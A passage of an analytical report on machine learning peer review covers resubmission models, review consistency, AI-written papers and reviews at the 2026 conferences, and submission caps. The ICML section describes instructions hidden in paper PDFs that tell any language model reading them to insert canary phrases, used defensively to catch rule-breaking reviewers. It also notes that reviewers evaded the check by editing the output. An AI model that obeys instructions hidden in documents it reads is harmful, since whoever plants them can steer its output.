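| 100% | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| 80% | 12,500 | 13,900 |
| 50% | 8,000 | 8,300 |

The extra reviewing caused by a lower acceptance rate falls quickly as more authors give up on rejected papers. If 80% of rejected papers are resubmitted, lowering acceptance from 25% to 20% adds 11% to the reviewers' work, compared with 25% if all of them are resubmitted, and the conference becomes smaller.

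Nobody has measured what share of rejected papers are resubmitted. Of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found about a third (427) published elsewhere. AAAI published 72 of them, partly because its deadline was six days after the NeurIPS decisions. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) traced 24,900 papers rejected by ICLR and found that 71.2% never appeared on arXiv or in any indexed publication. This suggests that many authors eventually give up, though some may have submitted to several more conferences first. In *Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation in which language models play the researchers, more than 80% of rejected papers went back for review. After ten simulated years, there were 2.6 to 2.8 submissions for every new paper.

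The formula ignores differences in quality between papers. Martínez-Rubio and Pokutta tried a version in which 15% of new papers are great, 70% average and 15% bad, and authors give up after six attempts. Lowering the acceptance rate from 35% to 20% increased the reviewers' work by 46%. It raised the share of bad papers that never got in from about 60% to 77%, and the share of average papers that never got in from 4% to 24%. With 5,000 new papers, this would keep out roughly 130 more bad papers and 700 more average ones. Martínez-Rubio and Pokutta guessed the proportions and each group's chances, and they call this a toy model.

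### When a long shot is worth taking

Authors also decide whether to submit a paper at all. Zhang and colleagues model this as a game in which a prestigious conference announces its standard and authors choose between trying for it and publishing somewhere easier. If authors know how good their papers are, they learn nothing from rejection, so anyone who submits keeps resubmitting until the paper is accepted. Each round, the conference rejects many papers that it will later accept. Papers barely good enough to be worth submitting create most of the reviewing work, because they need the most attempts. The conference therefore has to set its standard higher than the quality it wants, and the gap widens as reviews become noisier or the conference more prestigious.

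In *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, Bergstrom and Gross (2026) also model how the number of submissions in turn affects the quality of reviews. In their model, an elite journal has a fixed number of places, and an author submits if the reward for publishing there, multiplied by the chance of acceptance, exceeds the cost of submitting. If the reward is five times the cost, the author submits when the chance is above 20%.

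Noisier reviews give weaker papers a better chance of acceptance, so more authors submit them. The editor then has to give the best reviewers more work or use less accurate reviewers. This makes reviews noisier still, which attracts more weak papers in the next round. A larger career reward for publishing starts the same cycle, because authors will then submit papers that are less likely to be accepted.

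In this model, the fixed number of places slows the cycle because every extra submission makes acceptance harder for the rest. This effect is weaker at NeurIPS, where the number of places grows with submissions. The cycle could therefore be stronger at machine learning conferences than at the journals Bergstrom and Gross had in mind.

They also explain why one institution may do too little about it. A journal that rejects weak papers without review saves reviewers' time, but competitors that use the same reviewers get part of the benefit. Each journal therefore sends out more papers for review than would be best for all of them together. The same reasoning applies to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which share many reviewers. Bergstrom and Gross suggest paying reviewers, or passing old reviews along with a resubmitted paper so that new reviewers don't have to start from scratch. In Zhang and colleagues'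 analysis, keeping past reviews reduced the workload, though sometimes only slightly, without making the conference worse.

*Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) considers another proposal, a lottery in which authors may accept, say, a 10% risk that the journal discards their paper before review. With fewer papers to read, reviewers judge the rest more accurately. The paper proves that if scientists care enough about the quality of the literature, those with weak papers will choose to enter.

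The benefit depends on how strongly noise responds to workload, and Tang and colleagues assume an extremely strong response. In their formula, a 10% cut in the number of papers reduces the typical error in a review by 57%, though they acknowledge that there is little data to calibrate this. They also find that the lottery achieves almost none of its possible benefit when researchers give 90% of the weight to their own publication. A student who needs a paper for a doctoral application probably gives it a similar weight. But Tang and colleagues leave out the cycle in which noisy reviews attract more submissions, so they may be underestimating what a lighter workload would achieve.

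This lottery and the self-restraint in Bergstrom and Gross's model both depend on authors recognising their weaker papers. The 2021 program chairs surveyed authors, who typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance when the true rate was about 26%. Co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better about a third of the time. Authors this optimistic may submit papers with little chance of acceptance without realising it, regardless of how noisy reviewing is.

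### Whether growth has made reviews noisier

Beygelzimer and colleagues tested the common complaint that reviewing at NeurIPS had become more arbitrary and found no sign of it, even though submissions had risen more than fivefold between the two experiments. This is evidence against the idea that growth has degraded reviewing.

Excluding the 118 papers that authors withdrew, Huang calculates that the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers in 2021, almost the same as the 25.9% in 2014. Including them lowers the 2021 rate to 23.0%, because the committees could not disagree on withdrawn papers. A small change between the two years could still have gone unnoticed, since the first experiment had only 166 papers and the true rate in 2014 could have been anywhere from about 19% to 33%.

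One reason for the stability may be that conferences recruited reviewers as fast as submissions grew. NeurIPS had 1,474 reviewers for 1,678 papers in 2014, more than 8,000 for 9,122 in 2021, and 20,518 for 21,575 in 2025, or at most about 1.14 papers per reviewer in each of those years. In the models above, growth causes noise because reviewers are overworked or less able. By this measure, the workload at NeurIPS did not increase, although many people now review for other conferences too. There is also little sign that reviewers became less able, since the thousands who joined before 2021 seem to have agreed with one another about as well as their predecessors did.

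The largest increases in submissions came after 2021. The 2025 NeurIPS chairs believe that scale now makes reviewing noisier, because they had to recruit more first-time area chairs and new subjects attract papers before there are enough experts to review them. They were in a good position to notice this, but they did not measure the effect.

No one has published another two-committee experiment since 2021. The nearest substitute is Huang's analysis of 36,113 papers and 134,912 public reviews from ICLR between 2017 and 2025, a period when submissions grew 24-fold. Huang estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the papers and how much from the reviewers, then simulated two committees for each paper. With the number of reviewers ICLR used, the simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no significant upward trend.

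With the number of reviewers held at two, disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. But about two thirds of that increase disappears when withdrawn papers are included. More authors now withdraw weak papers before a decision, and the papers that remain are harder to tell apart. ICLR also went from three reviews per paper to four in 2021, which lowered the estimated disagreement for that year from 24.0% to 21.6%. If reviewing became a little less consistent, the organisers seem to have made up for it with extra reviews.

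Huang's method would have trouble detecting a serious decline in reviewing. For 2021 it gives a disagreement rate of 21.9% with four reviewers, below the 26.6% the experiment found. Huang also made the simulated reviewers about twice as noisy, and the result still fell within the experiment's margin of error. The data end before the large increases in submissions to ICLR for 2026 and 2027, so the claim that the present surge has made acceptance more arbitrary is untested.

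Repeating the two-committee experiment would show whether NeurIPS needs better reviewers or just more of them, and program chairs could do it with fairly little extra reviewing. In 2021, the chairs sent a tenth of all papers to a second committee, which increased the reviewing workload by about 10%. At NeurIPS 2026, a sample of 882 papers would have been less than 3% of submissions, and reviewing them a second time would have taken about 5,300 hours.

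### Agreement is not correctness

Even perfect agreement between committees would not prove that they were right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept the papers with the most references, and so always agree despite choosing badly. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that the noise model has the same limitation, because it counts any taste that all reviewers share as part of a paper's quality. In *APRES* (2026), committees of language models disagreed less often than the human committees at NeurIPS, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes as each other.

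Cortes and Lawrence see some value in inconsistency. If reviewers sometimes misjudge an unusual kind of paper, it is better that they do so unpredictably, so that the paper has a chance elsewhere. Safety research could benefit from this unpredictability when its questions are unfamiliar to most reviewers. A field-wide prejudice against such work would do more harm than random errors, and the two-committee experiments could not have detected it.

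For outsiders who rely on safety results, the most worrying disagreements are those where one committee missed an error. In 2021, some committees found incorrect proofs or faulty methods that their counterparts had overlooked. NeurIPS rejected four papers because one committee found a fatal flaw after the other had recommended acceptance, in one case as a spotlight. These four were about 1% of the committees' acceptances. At the same rate, around 20 of the 2,036 accepted papers outside the experiment had a fatal flaw that a second committee would have caught, and more could have flaws that both would have missed.

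The committees were much less consistent about ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to reviewers being unsure what to flag. Whether a paper with a potentially harmful application got special scrutiny therefore depended mostly on who reviewed it.

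## AI-written papers and reviews at the 2026 conferences

The two-committee experiments compared human reviewers of human-written papers. By the 2026 conferences, organisers could no longer assume that people had written either the papers or the reviews, because a language model can draft both in minutes. Three venues set rules on AI use and tried to enforce them. ICLR asked authors and reviewers to disclose their use of AI, and ICML barred many of its reviewers from using it. NeurIPS required anyone submitting a position paper, which argues for a view rather than reporting new results, to write the text themselves.

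### ICLR: disclosure and invented references

For its 2026 meeting, ICLR let authors draft papers with a language model if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the content. Reviewers could use one to correct spelling and grammar. Emi explains in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (2025) that having a model write the whole review could violate the code of ethics, because the reviewer would be passing off an outside opinion as their own and breaching confidentiality.

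Pangram sells software that estimates from the style of a passage whether a language model wrote it. The company ran this detector on ICLR's papers and reviews after someone offered a bounty for the analysis. The detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Authors seem to have relied on AI less than reviewers did, since only 9% of papers consisted mostly of AI text.

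Pangram also tested the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it classed none of them as fully AI-generated. Few of the 15,899 flagged reviews are therefore likely to be a person's unaided work, though some may be reviews that a person wrote and a model polished. Dudík cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which they often labelled polished reviews as AI-written. Pangram has a separate category for heavily edited text, which should reduce such errors, but the error rates Emi gives are for human-written text, not polished text.

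Reviews with more AI text also gave higher scores. Emi concludes that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. But reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have been more generous.

ICLR's program chairs did not trust AI detectors enough to punish anyone on a detector's result alone. In a statement during the review period, ICLR threatened to desk-reject papers that made extensive, undisclosed use of AI, as well as papers by reviewers who posted very poor reviews containing false claims or invented references. In each case, an area chair or senior area chair first had to find concrete evidence.

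The chairs ran two detectors on every review and alerted area chairs only when both classified a review as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs weighed the alert alongside other signs of poor work. According to ICLR's retrospective, reviewers repeatedly flagged for low quality will lose their place in the reviewer pool. The chairs gave no count of these reviewers and no comparison with the previous year, so outsiders cannot tell whether the policy changed how the 18,054 reviewers worked.

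Invented references are easier to prove than AI-written prose, because a cited paper either exists or does not. ICLR's software extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs checked the flagged references and the program chairs checked them again. At least three people looked at each paper before ICLR rejected it, and the authors could appeal. The chairs said that invented references partly explain the high total of 779 desk rejections, but did not say how many papers they rejected for this reason.

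*Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, cites an analysis by the detector company GPTZero that found invented references in at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025, equivalent to 1% of the papers in the main track. GPTZero's co-founder told Fortune (2026) that about half of these papers were probably AI-generated or made heavy use of AI.

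Jessica describes a debate about whether conferences should retract papers with false citations or let the authors correct them. A false citation may not affect a paper's results, but it shows that the authors did not check part of what they submitted. Someone who has to rely on a safety test they cannot repeat has good reason to care about that.

The leak of reviewers' identities interrupted ICLR's enforcement. Area chairs were supposed to look for problem reviews while authors and reviewers discussed the papers. On 27 November 2025, during this discussion, ICLR learned of the OpenReview bug that exposed people's names. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but a file covering more than 10,000 papers was already circulating, and by the next morning someone had posted comments on 600 papers naming their reviewers. According to ICLR, outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

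The chairs reset the reviews to the start of the discussion, rather than to the day before the leak, because some people may have known about the bug since 11 November. They considered starting again with new reviewers, but decided that the extra work would be unreasonable and would disrupt other conferences. The replacement area chairs worked in groups of three on difficult cases and had until 6 January to finish. Because the discussion was frozen, an area chair who suspected that a model had written a review could no longer question the reviewer there.

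### ICML: two policies and 497 rejected papers

In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using language models. For 2026, its program chairs surveyed reviewers and then offered two policies. The conservative policy banned language models at every stage of reviewing, apart from incidental use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and its related work and to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review.

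Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. ICML required those who insisted on it to be willing to review under it themselves. Half of the reviewers accepted either policy, 34% preferred the permissive one and 16% the conservative one. The chairs matched papers with compatible reviewers and gave each reviewer one policy for all the papers they reviewed. As a result, 63% of reviewers worked under the ban. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, stress that all of them had either chosen the ban or said they would accept it.

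To catch violations, the chairs put an instruction in each paper's PDF, hidden from human readers, for any language model reading the file to include two particular phrases in the review. The chairs drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by accident. They calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review written under the ban. A person also checked every match, in case the reviewer was pointing out the hidden text.

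The phrases appeared in 795 reviews by 506 people. Of these people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and the chairs desk-rejected the 497 papers for which they were the designated reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 were not the designated reviewer for any active paper, so only their reviews were removed. The chairs also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

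Co-authors lost their papers too, though they may have followed every rule. ICML had threatened to go further. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that a single low-quality AI-generated paper could lead to the rejection of every submission by any of its authors. They addressed the warning to the leaders of research groups, whose names appear on many papers. Collective punishment is unfair to some individuals, but it gives senior researchers a reason to check work that program chairs don't have time for.

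The hidden phrases caught only careless reviewers. The method was public for almost the whole review period, and anyone who rewrote the model's output could delete the phrases. In an anonymous survey after reviewing ended, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban told Dudík they had used a language model anyway. If that holds for all the reviewers the chairs did not catch, about 2,300 more people broke the rule, and the chairs caught fewer than one offender in five. Conscientious reviewers were more likely to answer the survey, so the true share of violations may be higher.

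Compliance was no better under the permissive policy, where 36.5% of reviewers admitted to at least one forbidden use, such as asking a model for a paper's weaknesses. Reviewers could report several uses, and 40.7% of the same group had used a model to check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention. Reviewers blamed their workload and said they were unsure which uses were allowed. If the growth in submissions causes the workload, it also makes the rules on AI harder to enforce.

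### What the ICML experiment can show

Most reviewers got a policy that matched their preference, so comparing everyone under the ban with everyone else would mix the effect of the ban with differences between people who preferred different policies. Dudík avoided this with two randomised comparisons.

In the first, the organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and moved a random tenth of them to the conservative one.

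| | Moved to the conservative policy | Left under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as human-written (from a sample) | 58.8% | 37.0% |

The second comparison randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. All of them had agreed to review under either policy, and all their assigned papers allowed the permissive one. On the 940 papers that had a reviewer from each group, the average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. This result covers less than 4% of ICML's 24,661 submissions and excludes reviewers who firmly preferred one policy.

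Both comparisons measure the effect of a rule, which is smaller than the effect of using AI because many people broke the rule. The first comparison allows a rough estimate of the effect of using AI.

1. According to Pangram, 41.2% of reviews of the papers moved to the conservative policy contained AI text, against 63.0% for the rest. The policy therefore made a difference of 21.8 percentage points.
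2. Allowing for chance, the papers left under the permissive policy scored between 0.02 points lower and 0.05 points higher.
3. If the policy affected scores only by changing how many reviews contained AI text, dividing the second result by the first gives the effect of AI text on a single review. It lies between about 0.1 points lower and 0.23 points higher.

AI text might raise a review's score slightly, but probably by no more than a quarter of a point on a six-point scale. This suggests that much of any larger gap between AI-written and human reviews at ICLR came from who used AI and on which papers. The estimate applies only to reviewers whose use of AI depends on the policy. Someone who lets a model write every review whatever the rules say would not affect the estimate, and that person's scores could be badly off.

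ICML's ban led to more human writing in reviews for authors who had asked for human reviewers, but it had no detectable effect on which papers the conference accepted. It seems to have made little difference to the chances of safety papers, as with papers on any other subject, though Dudík reports no separate results by topic.

### NeurIPS: 273 position papers with a score of 100%

The organisers of the NeurIPS position paper track let authors use AI freely in their research but limited it in the final text to "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to declare how they had used it. The organisers then ran Pangram's detector on the submissions, and 273 of 969 scored 100% (NeurIPS, 2026).

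The detector splits a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and flags each one it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated text. A paper's score is the share of its passages that the detector flags, so a paper can score 100% even if AI did not write every word. One heavily rewritten paragraph could be enough for a whole page to count toward the score. To reduce this problem, the chairs repeated the analysis with shorter passages.

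| Length of passage | Papers scoring 50% or more | Papers scoring 90% or more | Papers scoring 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% |

The software gave a score of 100% to either 273 or about 21 of the same papers, depending on the length of the passages it checked. Shorter passages also made it miss more AI-written text. When the chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers, all ten scored 100% with long passages and none did with short ones, although seven still scored at least 90%.

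The chairs based their decisions on the short passages and combined the scores with other evidence. They desk-rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions:

- 77 scored at least 90%.
- 79 scored at least 80% and had an author who had submitted several single-author papers or already had another desk rejection.
- 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or had left the declaration out.

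Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% with no other grounds for suspicion. Their authors had until 15 June to prove that they had followed the rule, for example with a version history showing that the main content existed before AI edited it.

To check whether the detector would wrongly flag innocent authors, the chairs first ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, written before ChatGPT, and none scored as high as 50%. A sample that small can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 2%, or 18 papers in 969, but the chairs also cite audits that put the rate below 0.1%, or about one paper. In another test, on ten short passages, the detector did not flag proofreading or light copy-editing by GPT-5.5 but did flag the uses that clearly broke the rule.

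Even a detector with no false positives would not show who came up with a paper's ideas. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, uses the NeurIPS case to work out when a flag justifies rejection. She supposes that 40% of authors write their own papers, 40% leave most of the thinking and the writing to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but let AI write them up. The detector would then flag 60% of the papers, and two thirds of those would come from authors who left most of the thinking to AI.

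Jessica also assumes that rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as accepting an unacceptable one. Rejecting flagged papers therefore makes sense only if more than two thirds of them are unacceptable, and her example is exactly on that borderline. If authors who only let AI write up their ideas made up 25% instead of 20%, with correspondingly fewer authors writing for themselves, the unacceptable share of flagged papers would drop to 62%, and a flag alone would not justify rejection. Jessica acknowledges that these percentages are guesses, and the right decision depends almost entirely on them because the detector's error rate is so small.

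The chairs defend the rule by arguing that reviewers cannot tell whether authors have verified every line of an AI-written paper, so when authors leave the writing to AI, reviewers have to do the checking. This argument applies regardless of who had the ideas. The chairs accept that careful and careless users of AI often look the same to others, and they think the burden of telling them apart should fall on authors. Jessica, despite her doubts about detectors, suspects that reading floods of questionable AI papers currently harms science more than discouraging people from writing with AI.

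The rule deterred few people. The share of position papers that scored 100% on the detector with long passages rose from 8.2% in 2025 to 28.2% in 2026, when the rule was in place. Perhaps authors did not expect the chairs to check. The 2027 submissions will show whether the 178 rejections made the threat credible or whether authors have merely learned to get past the detector. The track suits arguments about how to develop AI safely, but the chairs did not say how many of the rejected papers were about safety.

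### Asking authors about their papers

Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and ICML's scientific integrity chair, tested papers by questioning their authors, a method that does not depend on style. According to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin, he picked ten papers in August 2026 that the journal was about to desk-reject and invited their authors to discuss them first. One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one did not turn up. For three of the seven papers Shah discussed, the authors could not answer basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed or what a symbol meant.

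Shah chose papers that were already in trouble, so three in seven is weak evidence about submissions in general. But the test comes closer than a detector to measuring what Jessica wants to know, because an author who had the ideas and let AI write them up should pass easily, while one who left the thinking to AI should struggle.

Talking to authors might also take less time than it sounds. At half an hour per paper, conversations about all 30,709 papers at NeurIPS 2026 would take about 15,000 hours, or 8% of the estimated time spent on reviews. A conference could save most of that time by calling only authors whose papers had raised suspicion. Someone other than the reviewers would have to hold the conversations, because they would reveal who the authors were.

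### Paying and grading reviewers

Bans and detectors give reviewers no reason to write better reviews, only to avoid getting caught. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) proposes that authors rate the reviews they receive and that good reviewers earn formal recognition. Authors would give their ratings in a two-stage process designed to limit retaliation, because those who have just received a low score are likely to judge the reviewer unfairly.

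Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, proposes that reviewers earn points for their work and spend them at any participating conference. In Zhong's example, a review earns 1 point, an emergency review 2, and recognition as an outstanding reviewer another 3. Reviewers would lose 5 points for skipping a reviewing duty, and could spend 50 for an extra expert opinion on a disputed paper or 100 for free registration. Authors would also put down a deposit of about 10 points per submission, returned if the paper was accepted or was at least a fair attempt.

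The deposit is the part that could reduce submissions. Authors would lose it only if all the reviewers gave low scores, and the two-committee experiments suggest that reviewers agree most on clearly weak papers. It would therefore penalise hopeless submissions but not borderline ones. Zhong prefers points to a cash fee because a fee high enough to deter well-funded groups would shut out poorer ones.

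Zhong acknowledges that the number of points required would need adjusting. Reviewers at ICLR 2026 wrote about four reviews each, so at 1 point per review they would need two or three conferences to earn enough for one deposit and about 24 conferences to earn free registration. Zhong suggests giving newcomers some points to start with and refunding their first few deposits. Nobody could sell points or give them away, which would stop people from buying their way in. Conferences could also limit how many points a person earns in one cycle, and fellow reviewers and the area chair could vote to deduct points for a bad review.

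Zhong argues that small deductions could reach the many mediocre reviewers whom conferences now leave unpunished because desk rejection would be too harsh. The system would work best if several conferences shared it, but Zhong concedes that ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR rarely coordinate. Nobody has tested the system. Conferences already offer simpler rewards, such as free registration for ICML's top-rated 25% of reviewers in 2026, but neither Zhong nor Dudík reports whether these rewards improve reviews.

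All these schemes need someone to recognise a good review, and the ICML results suggest that length easily misleads people. Area chairs at ICML gave longer reviews higher ratings. In the first randomised comparison, they also slightly preferred reviews written under the permissive policy, but Dudík found that controlling for length halved this preference. In an earlier NeurIPS experiment, evaluators rated reviews more highly when researchers had padded them with useless text. If authors and area chairs judge reviews this way, rewards will encourage reviewers to let a language model lengthen their reviews.

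### AI as an assistant to reviewers

Some researchers want to build AI into reviewing openly instead of trying to keep it out. Wei, Holt and colleagues (2026) propose in *The ML Community Must Build an AI-Augmented Peer-Review Ecosystem* that language models check claims against the literature, point out vague criticism to reviewers and summarise disagreements for area chairs, while people continue to make the decisions. More than half of ICML's survey respondents supported some kind of trial of clearly labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, and 30% opposed it.

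The best evidence for such help comes from a randomised study at ICLR 2025 that covered more than 20,000 reviews. A language model read reviewers' drafts and suggested improvements, and about 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. Judges who did not know which version was revised found the revised reviews more informative. The model commented on the review while the reviewer still judged the paper, which may explain why the suggestions helped.

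Reviewers' own reports are less reliable. Of the ICML reviewers who had used AI, 76% said it improved their reviews and 76% said it saved them time. Yet when the organisers randomly assigned reviewers to two groups, area chairs saw no difference in review quality between the groups. AI may still have saved time, which would matter to reviewers with too many papers to read.

Language models seem more consistent than people, as the committees in *APRES* were. But averaging the scores of several copies does not remove an error they all make.

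The model of review noise from the NeurIPS experiments shows how much this could matter. In that model, paper quality accounts for 55% of the variation in a human committee's average score, and two committees' scores have a correlation of 0.55. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI reviewer's error has a variance of 1, compared with about 2.45 for a human reviewer, and that half of that variance comes from errors shared by every copy of the AI reviewer.

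- The average of three AI reviews has a variance of 1 for quality, 0.5 for the shared error and 0.5/3 for the rest, or 1.67 in total.
- Two AI committees share both the quality and the common error, so their scores correlate at 1.5/1.67, or 0.90.
- Quality accounts for only 1/1.67, or 60%, of the variation in each committee's average score.

Agreement between committees would rise from 0.55 to 0.90, while accuracy would hardly improve. A conference that judged AI reviewers by their consistency could easily overestimate them. Authors could also learn to exploit a shared blind spot, and some ICML respondents warned that people would start tailoring papers to language models.

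Testing whether AI reviewers find deliberately planted errors would be more useful. Dudík cites an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a planted flaw, while GPT-4, now an old model, could identify some such flaws. Wei and colleagues caution that automatic reviewers still struggle with deeper faults, such as contradictions and bad reasoning. In safety research, a missed error could lead someone to trust a dangerous system, so even a modest improvement on one in 79 would be valuable. Program chairs could measure any improvement by planting errors in a few safety papers, with the authors' consent, and comparing reviewers with and without an AI assistant.

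## Limits on how many papers an author may submit

A submission limit caps how many papers one person may submit in a cycle, month or year. It is the most direct way for organisers to reduce submission volume. It is also simpler to enforce than rules that rely on hidden text or AI-text detectors, because organisers only have to count names. Those methods catch people only after they have broken a rule, and only if someone checks the evidence.

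Such limits are older than the current surge. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists those that conferences had adopted by 2025. IJCAI began with a limit of ten papers per author in 2018, cut it to six in 2020 and then settled on eight. AAAI chose ten in 2023, and KDD, a data-mining conference, chose seven in 2024. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, set a limit of 25 in 2025 and, according to Arbuzov and colleagues, has the same limit for 2027.

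### How the rules count papers

ICLR's 2027 author guidelines set two limits. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, and each author may appear on at most one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. To qualify, a person needs one accepted paper at any of 25 listed venues in machine learning, language processing, computer vision, general AI or robotics. ICLR flags excess papers when authors register their abstracts. If an author still exceeds a limit at the full-paper deadline, ICLR rejects the excess papers at random.

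On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Volunteer moderators used to restrict the few people who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write, but AI has made it unclear how much one person can plausibly write. According to a Mathstodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026), rejected papers count towards the limit, but papers that a co-author submits do not. Since 2024, arXiv has also allowed each submitter only three active submissions at a time.

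Because arXiv counts submitters rather than authors, the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns submitting. Even five people who write all their papers together could submit five times as many this way as they could if each paper counted against every author's limit.

| Venue | Limit | Most papers the five could submit in a year |
|---|---|---|
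| arXiv | Two a month per submitter | 120 |
| CVPR 2027 | 25 per author | 25 |
| ICLR 2027, if one of them qualifies as a reviewer | 20 per author | 20 |
| ICLR 2027, if none of them does | One per author | 1 |
| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | A yearly budget per author | 6 |

### A budget that depends on the number of authors

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) uses a formula by Nihar Shah, the editor-in-chief who questioned authors about their papers. In *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, Shah (2026) objects that an ordinary cap counts a paper with one author the same as a paper with twenty, although the second takes up reviewers' time on behalf of twenty people. A supervisor who reaches the cap can also prevent students from submitting, even if the students have written very little. Conferences could divide each paper equally among its authors when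 counting submissions, but people could then submit far more by adding friends' names.

Shah's formula is a compromise between these two rules. According to TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, the formula allows an author who always works alone to submit two papers a year, and one who always works in groups of nine to submit nine.

1. Each author starts the year with a budget of 2.
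2. A paper with *a* authors costs each of them 1/(1 + 1/2^*p* + 1/3^*p* + … + 1/*a*^*p*).
3. The value of *p* must make a nine-author paper cost 2/9, so that nine of them use up the budget. This gives a *p* of about 0.54.

A solo paper counts as 1, which is half the year's budget, and a nine-author paper uses a ninth of the budget. One solo paper and four nine-author papers use 1/2 + 4/9, or 17/18, of the budget. A fifth nine-author paper would bring the total to 19/18, so it would have to wait until the next year.

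| Authors on each paper | Share of each author's budget | Papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 30% | 3 |
| 3 | 22% | 4 |
| 5 | 16% | 6 |
| 9 | 11% | 9 |

TMLR doubles the submission allowance of its reviewers and editors. Every author of a paper must have enough allowance left to submit it. A paper uses the same amount even if the journal desk-rejects it, so people who write carelessly use up their own allowance.

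The formula still leaves some reward for adding names. Shah assumes that the first author of a paper with *a* authors gets a share of the credit equal to 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*), which is the cost formula with a *p* of 1. At TMLR's value of *p*, someone who works alone can earn 2 units of credit a year, while a first author who adds eight idle co-authors to every paper can submit nine papers and earn 9/2.83, or about 3.2. The eight would have to spend their own budgets on these papers, and TMLR's authorship rules forbid listing idle co-authors. If TMLR used a *p* of 1, extra names would reduce the credit as fast as the cost, so a first author would gain nothing by adding them, but nine-author groups could then submit only five papers a year.

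### Why ICLR limited newcomers

The ICLR chairs argue that experts are the scarce resource, because there may not be enough people able to judge all the papers when newcomers greatly outnumber experienced researchers. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the program committee. The organisers desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted those that went to full review at about half the rate of other papers. Given ICLR's totals for that year, the rates were roughly 15% and 31%. Even so, about 450 accepted papers came from this group, and the chairs call many of them excellent.

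(These figures do not quite fit ICLR's retrospective. A quarter of 20% of all submissions would be about 980 papers, but the retrospective lists only 779 desk rejections in total. The percentages may be loose, or the chairs may have counted a different set of papers.)

The newcomer limit can't remove many papers. About 40% of the papers with no committee member among their authors had an author who submitted more than one such paper. These made up 8% of all submissions. If each of these authors had two such papers, a limit of one would have blocked half of them, or 4% of all submissions. The true figure could be lower because the 2027 limit exempts papers by authors who were qualified to review but did not serve on the committee.

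The cap of 20 affects even fewer people. Under 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026, and nobody had more than 20 papers accepted. The chairs find it hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to 20 papers and say they could have defended a much lower cap. They didn't set one because junior researchers in large groups often cannot control which papers their supervisor joins. The cap also stops an experienced researcher from exempting any number of newcomers' papers from the newcomer limit by adding their name.

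ICLR requires anyone on three or more papers to review six, so an author with 20 papers has to review no more than an author with three. At four reviews per paper, those 20 papers need 80 reviews, most of which must come from co-authors or other reviewers. If reviewers are scarce, requiring more reviews for each additional paper would address the shortage more directly than a cap on submissions that few authors reach.

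The chairs acknowledge several drawbacks. Established researchers from other fields may count as newcomers, and junior researchers may have several good papers waiting after poor reviews elsewhere. The limit also gives qualified reviewers a reason to offer "gift authorships", in which they are listed as authors on work they did not do. ICLR would still get some reviewing from such a deal, because every paper with a qualified author must have one of its authors registered to review at least three papers. But readers would no longer know who did the research, and the chairs have asked people to report any offers.

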